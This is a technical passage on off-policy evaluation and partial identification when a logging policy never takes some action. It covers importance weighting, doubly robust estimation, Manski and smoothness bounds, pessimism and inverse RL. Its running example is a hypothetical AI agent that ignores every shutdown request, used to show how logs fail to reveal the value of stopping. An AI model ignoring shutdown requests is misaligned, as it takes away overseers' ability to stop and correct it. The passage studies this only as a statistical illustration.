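Extrapolated estimates can also look precise when they are wrong. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* simulates a deterministic logging policy with 50,000 records per run. The direct method, using a misspecified linear model, gave estimates that were too high by 0.34 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.012 between runs. An analyst who judged the error by that spread would have greatly underestimated it.

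A good reward model can extrapolate well. Methods that relied on predicted rewards performed well in most of the experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, which used image classification and credit-card data, but they did substantially worse when the team hid some of the input features from the model. An operator can't tell from the log which of these cases applies.

### Combining weighting and prediction

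The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show that the estimate is unbiased under full support if either the outcome model or the logging probabilities are correct. Developers of AI systems can often record those probabilities exactly, which makes the method attractive. But the correction uses only recorded outcomes. For an action that the logging policy never takes there is nothing to correct with, so the model's whole error remains:

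$$\text{bias} = E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

In the example, all 2,000 tasks with a request get a weight of zero, and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct one. Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on nine classification datasets and found it unbiased, with less variance than weighting. Their simulated logging policy chose uniformly at random among all the actions, so no action was missing.

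The operator could get any of these results from the same log:

| Method | Implied score for stopping | Estimated value of the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, scores from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Weighting, scores from −1 to 0, converted back | 1 | 0.80 |
| Weighting, divided by the sum of the weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Direct or doubly robust, one regression | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Direct or doubly robust, separate regressions | 0 | 0.60 |
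| Truth | 0.80 | 0.76 |

### Two worlds with the same log

A better estimator would not solve the problem. If stopping scores 0.80 on average in one world and 0.10 in another that is otherwise identical, an agent that never stops produces the same records in both. An estimator uses only those records, so it returns the same number in both worlds. The target policy is worth 0.76 in the first and 0.62 in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them. This holds for every method, including a large neural network, and for a log of any length.

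Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, call evaluation "hopeless" if the logging policy never chooses the action in question. They also prove that evaluation can fail even when the log contains many instances of every action. In their example, two situations are equally common. The logging policy takes action 0 in situation 0 and action 1 in situation 1, and the target policy does the opposite.

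| Situation | Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The two worlds produce identical logs, yet the target policy is worth 0 in world A and 1 in world B. This happens even though each action makes up half of the log, so evaluating the target policy requires logged stops in the situations where it would stop, not just a high overall count of stops.

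To get further, an analyst needs new data or an assumption that rules out some of the worlds. The assumption can be weak. Manski-type bounds may use only the limits of the scoring scale, and other bounds assume that similar situations have similar outcomes.

### Very rare actions

If the agent does stop, but only rarely, weighting is unbiased again. The estimate may still be useless, because a few records carry most of the weight. Analysts often measure this with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

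$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. For the log of 10,000 tasks, with the expected number of stops in each case, it works out as follows:

| Chance of stopping when asked | Stops in the log | Weight of each stop | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 8,333 |
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 1 | 3,571 |
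| 1% | 20 | 100 | 1 | 481 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.8 | 8,000 |

In the last row, the agent never stops, so the large weights disappear along with the action and the effective sample size returns to 8,000. An operator who looked only at that figure would mistakenly think the log was adequate, so it's worth checking the mean weight as well.

If the chance of stopping were one in a million, about 998 logs in 1,000 would contain no stops, and weighting would put the score for stopping at 0. Nearly all of the others would contain a single stop, with a weight of a million. If the task with that stop scored 1, the estimated score for stopping would be 500, even though the maximum possible score is 1. The estimates would average 0.80 over many logs, but the operator has only one log.

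Many analysts cap the weights to prevent this, but the cap brings back the bias. If the agent stops once in a thousand requests and the cap is 100, the estimate includes only a tenth of the value of stopping, or 0.08 instead of 0.80.

A doubly robust estimate handles rare actions better than plain weighting, because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. Suppose the agent stops once in a thousand requests, the log contains about two stopped tasks, and each scores either 0 or 1. By the variance formulas of Dudík and colleagues, the standard error of the estimated score for stopping is about 0.63 with plain weighting and 0.29 with a doubly robust estimate whose model is off by 0.1. A perfect model would only reduce it to 0.28, because outcomes vary and the log contains so few of them.

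### Tasks with many steps

An agent usually takes many actions in a task, and the weight of the whole task is the product of the ratios at each step. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the task has $H$ steps, then

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

With a ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is $2^{20}$, or about a million. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) calls this problem the "curse of horizon". *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that the number of recorded tasks needed for a good estimate can grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even if the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

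The curse can occur even when no action is missing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes an environment with a single state and two actions. The logging policy picks an action at random at every step, while the target policy might always pick the same one. With 20 steps, only about one recorded task in a million matches the target policy at every step, and all the others get a weight of zero. A log of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly give an estimate of 0, even though it would contain about 10,000 examples of each action in the only state, which is plenty to estimate each action's average reward.

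Jiang and Xie therefore recommend methods that work with states instead of whole tasks. One such method, *fitted Q evaluation*, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. It repeatedly fits $Q(s,a)$ to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The log then has to cover the states the target policy reaches and the actions it takes there, but no single recorded task has to contain them all.

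This helps less with a language-model agent, because its state is normally the whole transcript so far, which almost never occurs twice. The method therefore needs a model of which transcripts are alike, so the estimate depends on extrapolation again.

### Coverage and pessimism

Judging a single policy requires data only on what that policy does, but learning a good policy from a fixed log (*offline reinforcement learning*) seems to require more. The learner compares many policies and may choose one that takes an action missing from the log, whose value it has badly overestimated. Much of the earlier theory therefore assumed that the log covered everything any policy might do.

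Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a weaker condition. They define

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of the best policy's steps that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the same share in the log. $C^*$ is infinite if the best policy relies on anything that the log lacks. Other gaps in the log don't affect it.

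This condition is enough if the learner is *pessimistic*, which means that it ranks policies by a cautious lower bound on their value. Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound that holds for every policy with high probability, let $w(\pi)$ be the distance from the bound to the true value $V(\pi)$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest bound. Then, for the best policy $\pi^*$,

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi^*)\;=\;V(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*).$$

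The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is at most $w(\pi^*)$, so the bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. For a choice among actions in a single situation with $N$ records, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss is at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the logging policy's if $C^*$ is infinite.

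In the shutdown example, suppose the log contains 200 stops with a mean score of 0.80. Hoeffding's 95 percent lower bound is then about 0.71 for stopping and 0.57 for continuing, so a pessimistic learner stops. With only 10 stops and the same mean, the bound for stopping falls to 0.41 and the learner continues. With no stops, the bound is 0, the lowest possible score, and the learner continues however good stopping is.

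Pessimism protects against untested actions that would turn out badly. But if the log comes from an agent that ignores every shutdown request, a pessimistic learner will ignore them too. The learner assigns stopping a value of zero only to choose between policies, so an evaluator shouldn't report that zero as the value of stopping.

Rashidinejad and colleagues list several other ways to be conservative. Some methods lower the estimated value of unseen actions, some build a pessimistic model of the environment, and others keep the new policy close to the logging policy, much as language-model training penalizes drift from a reference model. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) cites research in which pessimism was one of many rules with equally good worst-case guarantees.

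In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, forbidding all unsupported actions worked poorly, and they suspect this is because it often ruled out the best action. Giving those actions the lowest possible reward typically worked better, but not as well as limiting how often the new policy could take them.

### Variation in records that look deterministic

A log can contain both actions even if each system that produced it was predictable. For example, a company may have alternated between several versions of a system, some of which stop when asked while others continue. Langford and colleagues show that such a log identifies the value of any policy that, in each situation, picks one of the actions that the versions would have picked there. This requires that the choice of version did not depend on the situation. If the company used the newer version only for easier tasks, its stops would provide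 little evidence about the value of stopping on harder ones.

A single deterministic policy can still switch from one action to another at a threshold, and cases just on either side are nearly alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses these cases as a natural experiment. For each case $x$, the method averages the logging policy's probability of an action over a small neighbourhood and takes the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks. This limit is strictly between 0 and 1 only where the policy randomises or where $x$ lies on a boundary. If expected outcomes change smoothly with $x$, the difference in outcomes across the boundary identifies the action's effect only for cases on the boundary.

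To evaluate an arbitrary policy, the method also has to assume that the difference between any two actions is the same in every situation. In the simulation where the direct method was off by 0.34, the boundary method was off by about 0.05. However, the simulated data satisfied this assumption, so the result doesn't show how the method performs when the assumption is false.

The paper applies the method to coupons from Mercari, an online marketplace that selected the 80 percent of customers whom a model expected to respond most. Selected customers spent less than the others, by 17 percent of average spending, apparently because they were less inclined to buy in the first place. Near the threshold, selection raised spending by 35 to 92 percent of the average, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Each extra dollar of coupon cost brought in an estimated 80 to 134 dollars of purchases,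 and the company needed more than 10 to break even. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 130 dollars for the narrowest neighbourhood and 28 for the widest. They support offering coupons to slightly more customers, but not necessarily to everyone.

The same comparison would work for a filter that blocks requests to an AI model when a risk score passes a threshold. It would identify the effect of answering borderline requests, but not those with the highest scores, which are far from the boundary and probably matter most for safety. The comparison can't be used for an agent that ignores every shutdown request, because its behavior has no boundary.

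Users can also supply the randomness. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, consider a system that always shows the same ranked list to the same kind of user. The list never varies, but users click on different items. The method weights each click by how much more likely it would be under the new policy:

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \frac{p(x_i,a,\pi)}{p(x_i,a,\pi_0)}\,C_i(a)\,R_i(a).$$

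Here $p(x,a,\pi)$ is the probability that user $x$ clicks on item $a$ under policy $\pi$, $C_i(a)$ is 1 if the user clicked on $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $R_i(a)$ is the reward that follows a click, such as a purchase.

Given the true click probabilities, this identifies the total reward of the new ranking policy if two conditions hold. Every item that a user might click on under the new policy must have had some chance of a click under the old one. The expected reward after a click must depend only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the list.

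In practice, nobody knows the click probabilities for lists that the system has never shown, so the method still has to extrapolate to untaken actions, though it extrapolates clicks instead of purchases. Tanaka and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a small neural network trained on the log. This added only a little bias in simulations with six items, where every list contained all six. The bias was noticeable in a test on video recommendations, with ten videos and lists of six, where some videos had no chance of a click under the old policy. Even there, the method had smaller errors than the existing ones.

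*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) bases its weights on people's past situations. A bank may never lend to people who are currently unemployed, but some people who were unemployed a year ago have since found work and received loans. Weights based on last year's situation can therefore be finite even when weights based on the current situation are not. The method identifies the target policy's value if, among people with the same past situation and the same action, the outcome model's error doesn't vary with their current situation. The bank can't check this for loans to people who are unemployed now, because it has no outcomes for such loans.

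## Bounds on the missing value, and comparisons that need no bound

Even if an agent never stops when asked, we can still use its log to bound the value of a policy that would stop. In the shutdown example, the operator knows that every score lies between 0 and 1, so the average score for stopping must too. Statisticians call a value *partially identified* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single number. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further but are more likely to be false.

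### The worst and the best possible outcome

The simplest bounds are named after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. To compute them, split the value of the target policy $\pi$ into two parts, where $U(x)$ is again the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in situation $x$:

$$V(\pi) = E_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big] + E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

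The log identifies the first part, and the usual estimators work for it. For the second part, the analyst replaces every missing $q(x,a)$ with the lowest possible outcome $\ell$ to get a lower bound, and with the highest possible outcome $u$ to get an upper bound. The width of the resulting range is

$$(u-\ell)\;E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\Big],$$

which is the range of outcomes multiplied by how often the target policy takes an action missing from the log.

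In the example, the 8,000 ordinary tasks contribute $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$, and the 2,000 tasks with a shutdown request contribute between $0.2 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$. The value of the policy that stops when asked is therefore between 0.60 and 0.80. The current policy's value is 0.72, so switching would change the value by between −0.12 and +0.08, and the operator can't tell whether it would be an improvement.

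No estimator can narrow this range, since the log would look the same whether the stopped tasks would all have scored 0 or all have scored 1. More data of the same kind would make the figure of 0.60 more precise, but the upper bound would still be 0.20 above the lower one.

The change in value equals $0.2\,(m - 0.60)$, where $m$ is the unknown mean score for stopping. The change is positive if $m$ is above 0.60 and negative if it is below, and both are possible because scores range from 0 to 1. The operator could know the sign if the new policy also changed something that the log does cover. For example, if it raised the mean score in ordinary tasks by 0.16, that would add 0.128 to the total, and the overall change would be between +0.008 and +0.208.

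An operator who has to decide without knowing the sign can compare the possible losses. Switching could lose up to 0.12, while not switching could forgo up to 0.08. If the agent can randomise, stopping in response to 40 percent of requests minimises the largest possible loss, keeping it to 0.048 whatever $m$ is. Randomising would also produce the missing data, but few operators would want an agent that ignores 60 percent of shutdown requests.

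### Borrowing from similar situations

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, shorten the range by assuming that an action has similar expected outcomes in similar situations. The analyst chooses a distance $d(x,x')$ between situations and a number $L$ such that

$$|q(x,a) - q(x',a)| \le L\,d(x,x').$$

This is a *Lipschitz* condition, and $L$ is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of distance. If the log shows the action's outcome in situation $x'$, the outcome in an uncovered situation $x$ can differ from it by at most $L\,d(x,x')$. Each covered situation gives such a pair of limits, and the analyst keeps the tightest:

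$$\max_{x'}\big[q(x',a) - L\,d(x,x')\big] \;\le\; q(x,a) \;\le\; \min_{x'}\big[q(x',a) + L\,d(x,x')\big].$$

Any limit that falls outside the scoring scale is set to the nearest end of the scale. Uncovered situations don't tighten one another's limits, because a route from $x'$ to $x$ through a third situation is never shorter than the direct one. The computation needed to find the bounds therefore grows with the square of the number of records, compared with up to the fifth power for a general-purpose solver.

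Suppose the agent does stop when asked in some similar tasks outside the 10,000, with a mean score of 0.70, and that each of the 2,000 tasks is at a distance of 0.2 from them. With $L = 1$, the mean score for stopping in the 2,000 tasks lies between 0.50 and 0.90. The stopping policy is then worth between 0.70 and 0.78, and switching to it would change the value by between −0.02 and +0.06. Other values of $L$ give other ranges:

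| $L$ | Mean score for stopping | Value of the stopping policy | Change from 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.75 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0 to +0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.78 | −0.02 to +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.08 |
| 3.5 or more | 0 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.80 | −0.12 to +0.08 |

Switching is guaranteed to do no harm if $L$ is at most 0.5. Khan and colleagues recommend first deciding what a policy has to achieve, then finding the largest $L$ that still guarantees it, and finally asking whether that $L$ is plausible.

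Closer evidence also narrows the bounds. If the agent had stopped in a second group of tasks at a distance of 0.1, with a mean score of 0.75, then with $L = 1$ the score for stopping would lie between 0.65 and 0.85. The change in value would be between +0.01 and +0.05, so the operator would know that the change is positive.

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random, so the full records could be used to check the bounds. The team discarded some records to imitate a policy that never showed the less promising half of the articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then bounded the click rates of policies that would show those articles to some of these users.

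With $L = 1$, the bounds were 73.5 percent narrower than Manski's for the policy furthest from the log, which lacked support for 16.8 percent of the data points, and 91.5 percent narrower for the closest policy, which lacked support for 4.3 percent. A fitted model overestimated the click rates. For larger values of $L$, the bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data.

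### Why the log cannot supply the constant

We can use a log to show that $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two covered situations are 0.1 apart and their expected outcomes differ by 0.3, then $L$ must be at least 3. The expected outcome could still change more steeply somewhere in the gap, where the log has no data.

Finding even the lower limit can take a lot of data. In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues turned a classification dataset on yeast into simulated logs. The fitted outcomes were compatible with $L = 2$ in every run with 4,000 records, but in only about 11 percent of runs with 10,000. $L = 3$ remained compatible in every run, and with 10,000 records its bounds contained the true value, within a tolerance of 0.01, about 97 percent of the time.

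The gap could change abruptly for a shutdown request. The agent may have stopped only while reading files, which it can abandon at any point. If the 2,000 requests arrived while it was moving a database, stopping halfway could leave the data unusable. The operator could not learn this from the scores of file-reading tasks, however many it collected.

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of $L$. Khan and colleagues warn that when situations have very many features, most situations are far apart and the bounds become loose. If two transcripts of a language-model agent's work differ only in whether a command runs on a test server or a live one, most measures of text similarity would place them close together, but the consequences of stopping could be very different.

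The same idea works for actions that vary by degree. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) derives bounds for treatments such as doses, even when something unrecorded influenced who received which dose. The analyst must set two constants in advance, one for how quickly outcomes change with the dose and one for how quickly the chance of receiving a dose changes. Without such restrictions, Zhang notes, no estimator can give bounds narrower than the range of possible outcomes at doses that nobody received.

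For an agent, the degree could be the number of steps it takes after a shutdown request. Suppose the log contains only delays of five steps or more, and each step of delay changes the expected score by at most 0.02. Then the expected score for stopping at once is within 0.10 of the expected score for stopping after five steps.

### Knowing only the direction

Sometimes an analyst knows the direction in which outcomes change but not how quickly. For example, the expected outcome may get steadily worse as a patient's risk score rises. Khan and colleagues show that such a *monotonicity* assumption fits the same framework. A covered situation known to be worse gives a lower bound, and one known to be better gives an upper bound.

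The agent's mean score is 0.70 in the tasks where it stops. If those tasks are harder to interrupt safely than the 2,000 where it doesn't stop, stopping in the 2,000 would score at least 0.70 on average. The stopping policy would then be worth between 0.74 and 0.80, which is 0.02 to 0.08 more than the current policy. If the 2,000 are harder to interrupt safely, stopping in them would score at most 0.70 on average, and the change would be between −0.12 and +0.02. The operator doesn't need to choose a constant, only to assume which group is harder, but a wrong assumption would give a misleading answer.

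Adding smoothness with $L = 1$ to the first assumption limits the score to between 0.70 and 0.90, and the gain to between 0.02 and 0.06. In larger problems the combined bounds are harder to compute, because the bounds for one uncovered situation can tighten those for another.

A different monotonicity assumption is that stopping when asked never scores worse than continuing. If the operator assumed this, the change would lie between 0 and +0.08, but the operator would be assuming the answer to the question.

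### Assumptions that give a single number

Some assumptions are strong enough to determine the missing value exactly. Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, give the exact condition. Roughly, any two outcome patterns that the analyst considers possible must have the same overall average if they agree wherever the log has data. Polynomials meet this condition because a polynomial's values over any region determine it everywhere else. So if the expected score for stopping is a polynomial in the task's features, a log that covers only some tasks identifies the average over all of them.

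Extrapolating in this way can be fragile in practice. Suppose the agent stops only when a request comes early in a task. Its mean score is 0.85 if it stops at the very start, 0.80 if a fifth of the work is done and 0.73 if two fifths are done. The value of stopping is missing for 2,000 tasks in which the request came when four fifths of the work was done. The best straight line through the three means is off by less than 0.01 at each of them, and it predicts a score of 0.61 for stopping at four fifths. A quadratic curve fits all three exactly and predicts 0.53. The score for continuing was 0.60, so stopping looks slightly better than continuing if the line is used, but worse if the curve is used.

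More early stops would eventually show whether the line or the curve fits better over the first two fifths of the task, but not whether the same formula holds later. In the finite-sample guarantee that Cai and colleagues prove, halving the permitted error requires at least 16 times as many records.

### When the action is rare instead of absent

Worst-case bounds can be useful even if the log contains a few examples of the action. Suppose the agent stops once in a thousand requests and the log contains about two stops. The doubly robust estimate of the score for stopping then has a standard error of about 0.29, so the usual 95 percent interval for the policy's value is about 0.23 wide. Worst-case bounds that ignore those stops and assume only that scores lie between 0 and 1 give a width of 0.20. With 20 stops, the usual interval would be only about 0.07 wide, so it would be better than the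 worst-case bounds.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, turn this trade-off into a general method for comparing two actions whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action 1 in situation $x$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the expected outcomes of the two actions there. The analyst picks a threshold $c$ and ignores the records of an action wherever its probability is $c$ or less. This leaves

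$$\psi(c) = E\big[\mu_1\,\mathbf 1\{\pi > c\} - \mu_0\,\mathbf 1\{\pi < 1-c\}\big],$$

which counts every ignored outcome as 0. Allowing those outcomes to be as high as 1 gives the bounds

$$\psi(c) - \Pr(\pi \ge 1-c) \;\le\; E[Y(1)-Y(0)] \;\le\; \psi(c) + \Pr(\pi \le c).$$

The width of the bounds is the share of situations in which one of the actions is too rare. A higher threshold increases this share but removes the records with extreme weights, so the remaining estimate is more precise. The method tries a grid of thresholds and keeps the tightest bounds. To allow for this choice, it uses a slightly larger margin of error, with a multiplier of about 2.1 instead of the usual 1.96.

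Manski's original bounds on the difference between two actions always include zero, because they also allow for unrecorded influences on the choice of action. Susmann and colleagues assume that the records contain all such influences, so they need worst-case values only in the gaps. Their bounds exclude zero if the gaps are small compared with the effect elsewhere.

For example, suppose the agent obeys half of the shutdown requests of most kinds, but never stops for certain kinds that make up 5 percent of requests. Stopping scores 0.80 for the kinds where the agent sometimes stops, and continuing scores 0.60 for every kind. Then $\psi(0)$ is $0.95 \times 0.80 - 0.60 = 0.16$, and stopping scores between 0.16 and 0.21 higher than continuing, averaged over all requests.

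In simulations with a true effect of about 0.23, Susmann and colleagues first looked at samples that contained at least one record with a weight above 100. With 1,000 records, their bounds had an average width of 0.17, compared with 1.35 for standard doubly robust intervals. Their intervals excluded zero in every run, while the standard ones did so in 31 percent of runs. This comparison favors the bounds because it selects the samples that cause trouble for weighting. In ordinary samples of 100 records, the standard method excluded zero more often, in 51 percent of runs compared with 34 percent for their method.

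They also reanalyzed records of 5,735 hospital patients, of whom 2,184 received a catheter in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The doubly robust interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible effect. The new interval ran from −0.10 to −0.03, a reduction in survival of 3 to 10 percentage points. It was narrow because very few patients had a chance near 0 or 1 of getting the catheter. The result still depends on the 72 recorded features capturing everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and survival.

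### Catastrophic outcomes

All these ranges depend on a limit to how low a score can be. If a stopped task could end in a disaster that scores −1,000, the value of the stopping policy could be anywhere from −199.4 to 0.80. Rescaling the scores back to between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the range would still cover a fifth of the scale, while the difference between the observed means of 0.75 and 0.60 would shrink to about 0.00015. If losses have no limit, the value has no lower bound.

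Susmann and colleagues point out that the method needs a limit only on the average outcome in the gap, not on every outcome. A cap on the probability of extreme outcomes can provide that limit. In the example, if at most one stopped task in 10,000 would end in disaster and the others score at least 0, the mean score for stopping is at least −0.1 and the policy is worth at least 0.58. If the cap is one in 100, the lower bound on the policy's value falls to −1.4.

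The cap has to come from outside the log, for example from knowledge of what the agent was doing and which backups exist.

The problem is worse for requests that a model always refuses because an answer might help someone cause mass harm. Almost any worst-case calculation will then favor refusing, whatever the benefits of answering. Refusing may be the right policy, but the calculation supports it only because the assumed harm is so large. Assuming smoothness doesn't remove the need for a cap on the harm, because $L$ must be enormous if the outcome can jump to disaster between similar requests.

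### Comparing policies that share the gap

An operator often wants to know which of two policies is better, not how good each one is. Suppose both candidates stop when asked, and they differ only in how they handle ordinary tasks, in ways that the log covers. The first scores 0.75 in ordinary tasks and the second 0.78. Their values are

$$0.60 + 0.2\,m \quad\text{and}\quad 0.624 + 0.2\,m,$$

so the second is better by 0.024 whatever $m$ is. An operator who bounded each policy separately would get the ranges 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.624 to 0.824. These overlap almost completely and would wrongly suggest that the log can't settle the question.

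Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, states the general condition. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the log identifies the difference in value for every possible set of bounded outcomes if, and only if, the policies take each unsupported action with the same probability in every situation. Otherwise the width of the range is

$$(u-\ell)\;E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)\big|\Big].$$

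If two policies take different unsupported actions, both missing values widen the bounds on the difference between the policies. Suppose one policy stops when asked, the other hands the task to a colleague, and the log contains neither action. The difference in value can then be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.20, a range of 0.40, which is twice as wide as the range for either policy alone.

Li tested this on 1,930 public tasks in which a system either picks a software tool to meet a request or declines to use one. A correct choice of tool scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. The correct answers are public, but the simulated logs recorded the outcome of only one choice per task. In five of the runs, some tools could never appear in the log.

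The baseline in those five runs picked tools by matching words in the request. Li compared it with a learned selector and with two modified versions of that selector:

| Policy compared with the baseline | Runs in which the log identified the difference | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selector | 0 of 5 | 0.1315 |
| Declines whenever its choice is unsupported | 0 of 5 | 0.2111 |
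| Falls back on the baseline's choice | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The last version keeps the learned selector's choice if it matches the baseline's or if the log supports both. Otherwise it uses the baseline's choice, so the two policies never differ on an unsupported action. Declining widened the range, although it sounds more cautious, because the baseline still made its unsupported choices, including those the learned selector had originally shared. The log did not identify either policy's individual value in any of these comparisons.

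Sampling error remains even when the width is zero. Each test set had only 57 to 132 tasks, and the cautious confidence bounds showed no definite improvement in any of the 15 runs on these public tasks. With Li's formula, 100 tasks in which the correction for each record could vary by 2 points would give a 95 percent margin of about 0.27. The scale is only 2 points wide, so an improvement would have to be very large to show up.

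The fallback also keeps whatever the baseline does badly. If the baseline ignores shutdown requests and the candidate obeys them, the log contains no examples of stopping, so the fallback ignores the requests too. The operator can then measure the value of every change except the one to shutdown behavior.

### Changing the question to fit the data

Analysts sometimes avoid a gap in the data by evaluating a different policy or a different group of cases. The simplest way is to drop situations where an action is missing. In the shutdown example, this means discarding the 2,000 tasks with a shutdown request and reporting 0.75 for the rest. The figure is accurate, but only for tasks in which nobody asked the agent to stop. Susmann and colleagues object to this practice in general because it abandons the original question and the remaining group can be hard to describe.

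Restricting a system to actions that the log supports can also lower its utility. In another part of the study, Li simulated an office with eleven tools. A selector trained on logs that covered all the tools had an average utility of 0.51. When three tools never appeared in the logs, a selector trained on the other eight averaged 0.36. Hand-written rules that used the missing tools averaged 0.50, although the rules' value couldn't be identified from the logs.

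Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, consider policies that adjust the logging policy's probabilities instead of replacing them. If the logging policy takes an action with probability $\pi(x)$, the new policy multiplies the odds by a factor $\delta(x)$ and takes the action with probability

$$\frac{\delta(x)\,\pi(x)}{\delta(x)\,\pi(x) + 1 - \pi(x)}.$$

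The log identifies the value of every such policy without any positivity condition, because an action with zero probability in the log still has zero probability under the new policy. The factor can differ between situations, and the analyst can search for the factors that give the highest value, subject to a budget or fairness constraint if necessary.

These policies are also easier to evaluate when the action is rare. Suppose the agent obeys one in a thousand requests to stop. Each recorded stop gets a weight of about 10 when evaluating a policy with ten times the odds of stopping, compared with 1,000 for a policy that always stops, so the estimate depends much less on how any single stop turned out. But the policy with higher odds still stops less than 1 percent of the time, so its value is little evidence of how well an agent that always obeys would do. And if the agent never stops, all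 of these policies behave exactly as it does when asked to stop.

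## What demonstrations and human judgments say about actions nobody took

A log can't show how good an untaken action would have been, but people may have some idea. An overseer can watch what an experienced person does in the same situations, or ask people to rate the action. Watching can narrow the range of values consistent with the log if the person chooses well, and ratings can narrow it if the raters can foresee what the action would lead to.

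### What an expert's choices reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behavior to the reward that would explain it. Its data are demonstrations, which record situations and what an expert did in them, usually without scores. It normally assumes that the expert chose the best available action. Let $\pi_E(s)$ be the action that the expert always takes in state $s$, and let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the expected total reward, under a reward function $r$, from taking action $a$ and following the expert's policy afterwards. Then

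$$Q_r(s,\pi_E(s)) \;\ge\; Q_r(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inequality limits how good the untaken actions can be, but not how bad.

Many reward functions satisfy it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define the *feasible reward set* as

$$\mathcal R = \{\, r : J_r(\pi_E) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi) \,\},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. A reward function belongs to the set if no policy would earn more than the expert's. An older definition required the expert's action to be the best one in every state. This one requires it only in states that the expert reaches, since the others don't affect the expert's total.

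Suppose a skilled worker takes over the agent's tasks and always stops when asked. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the feasible set contains every pair of rewards in which stopping earns at least as much as continuing. It includes a reward of 1 for both actions, which would make ignoring a request harmless, and a reward of 1 for stopping and 0 for continuing, which would make ignoring a request as bad as the scale allows. The worker would behave the same way in both cases, so more demonstrations wouldn't show which pair is correct.

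Demonstrations become more useful when combined with the log. Suppose the worker would stop in all 2,000 tasks with a shutdown request, and is right that stopping gives the better score. Stopping would then average at least the 0.60 that the agent scored by continuing, so switching would change the total value by between 0 and +0.08. Simply assuming that stopping is never worse gives the same range, but the worker's choices provide some evidence for that assumption.

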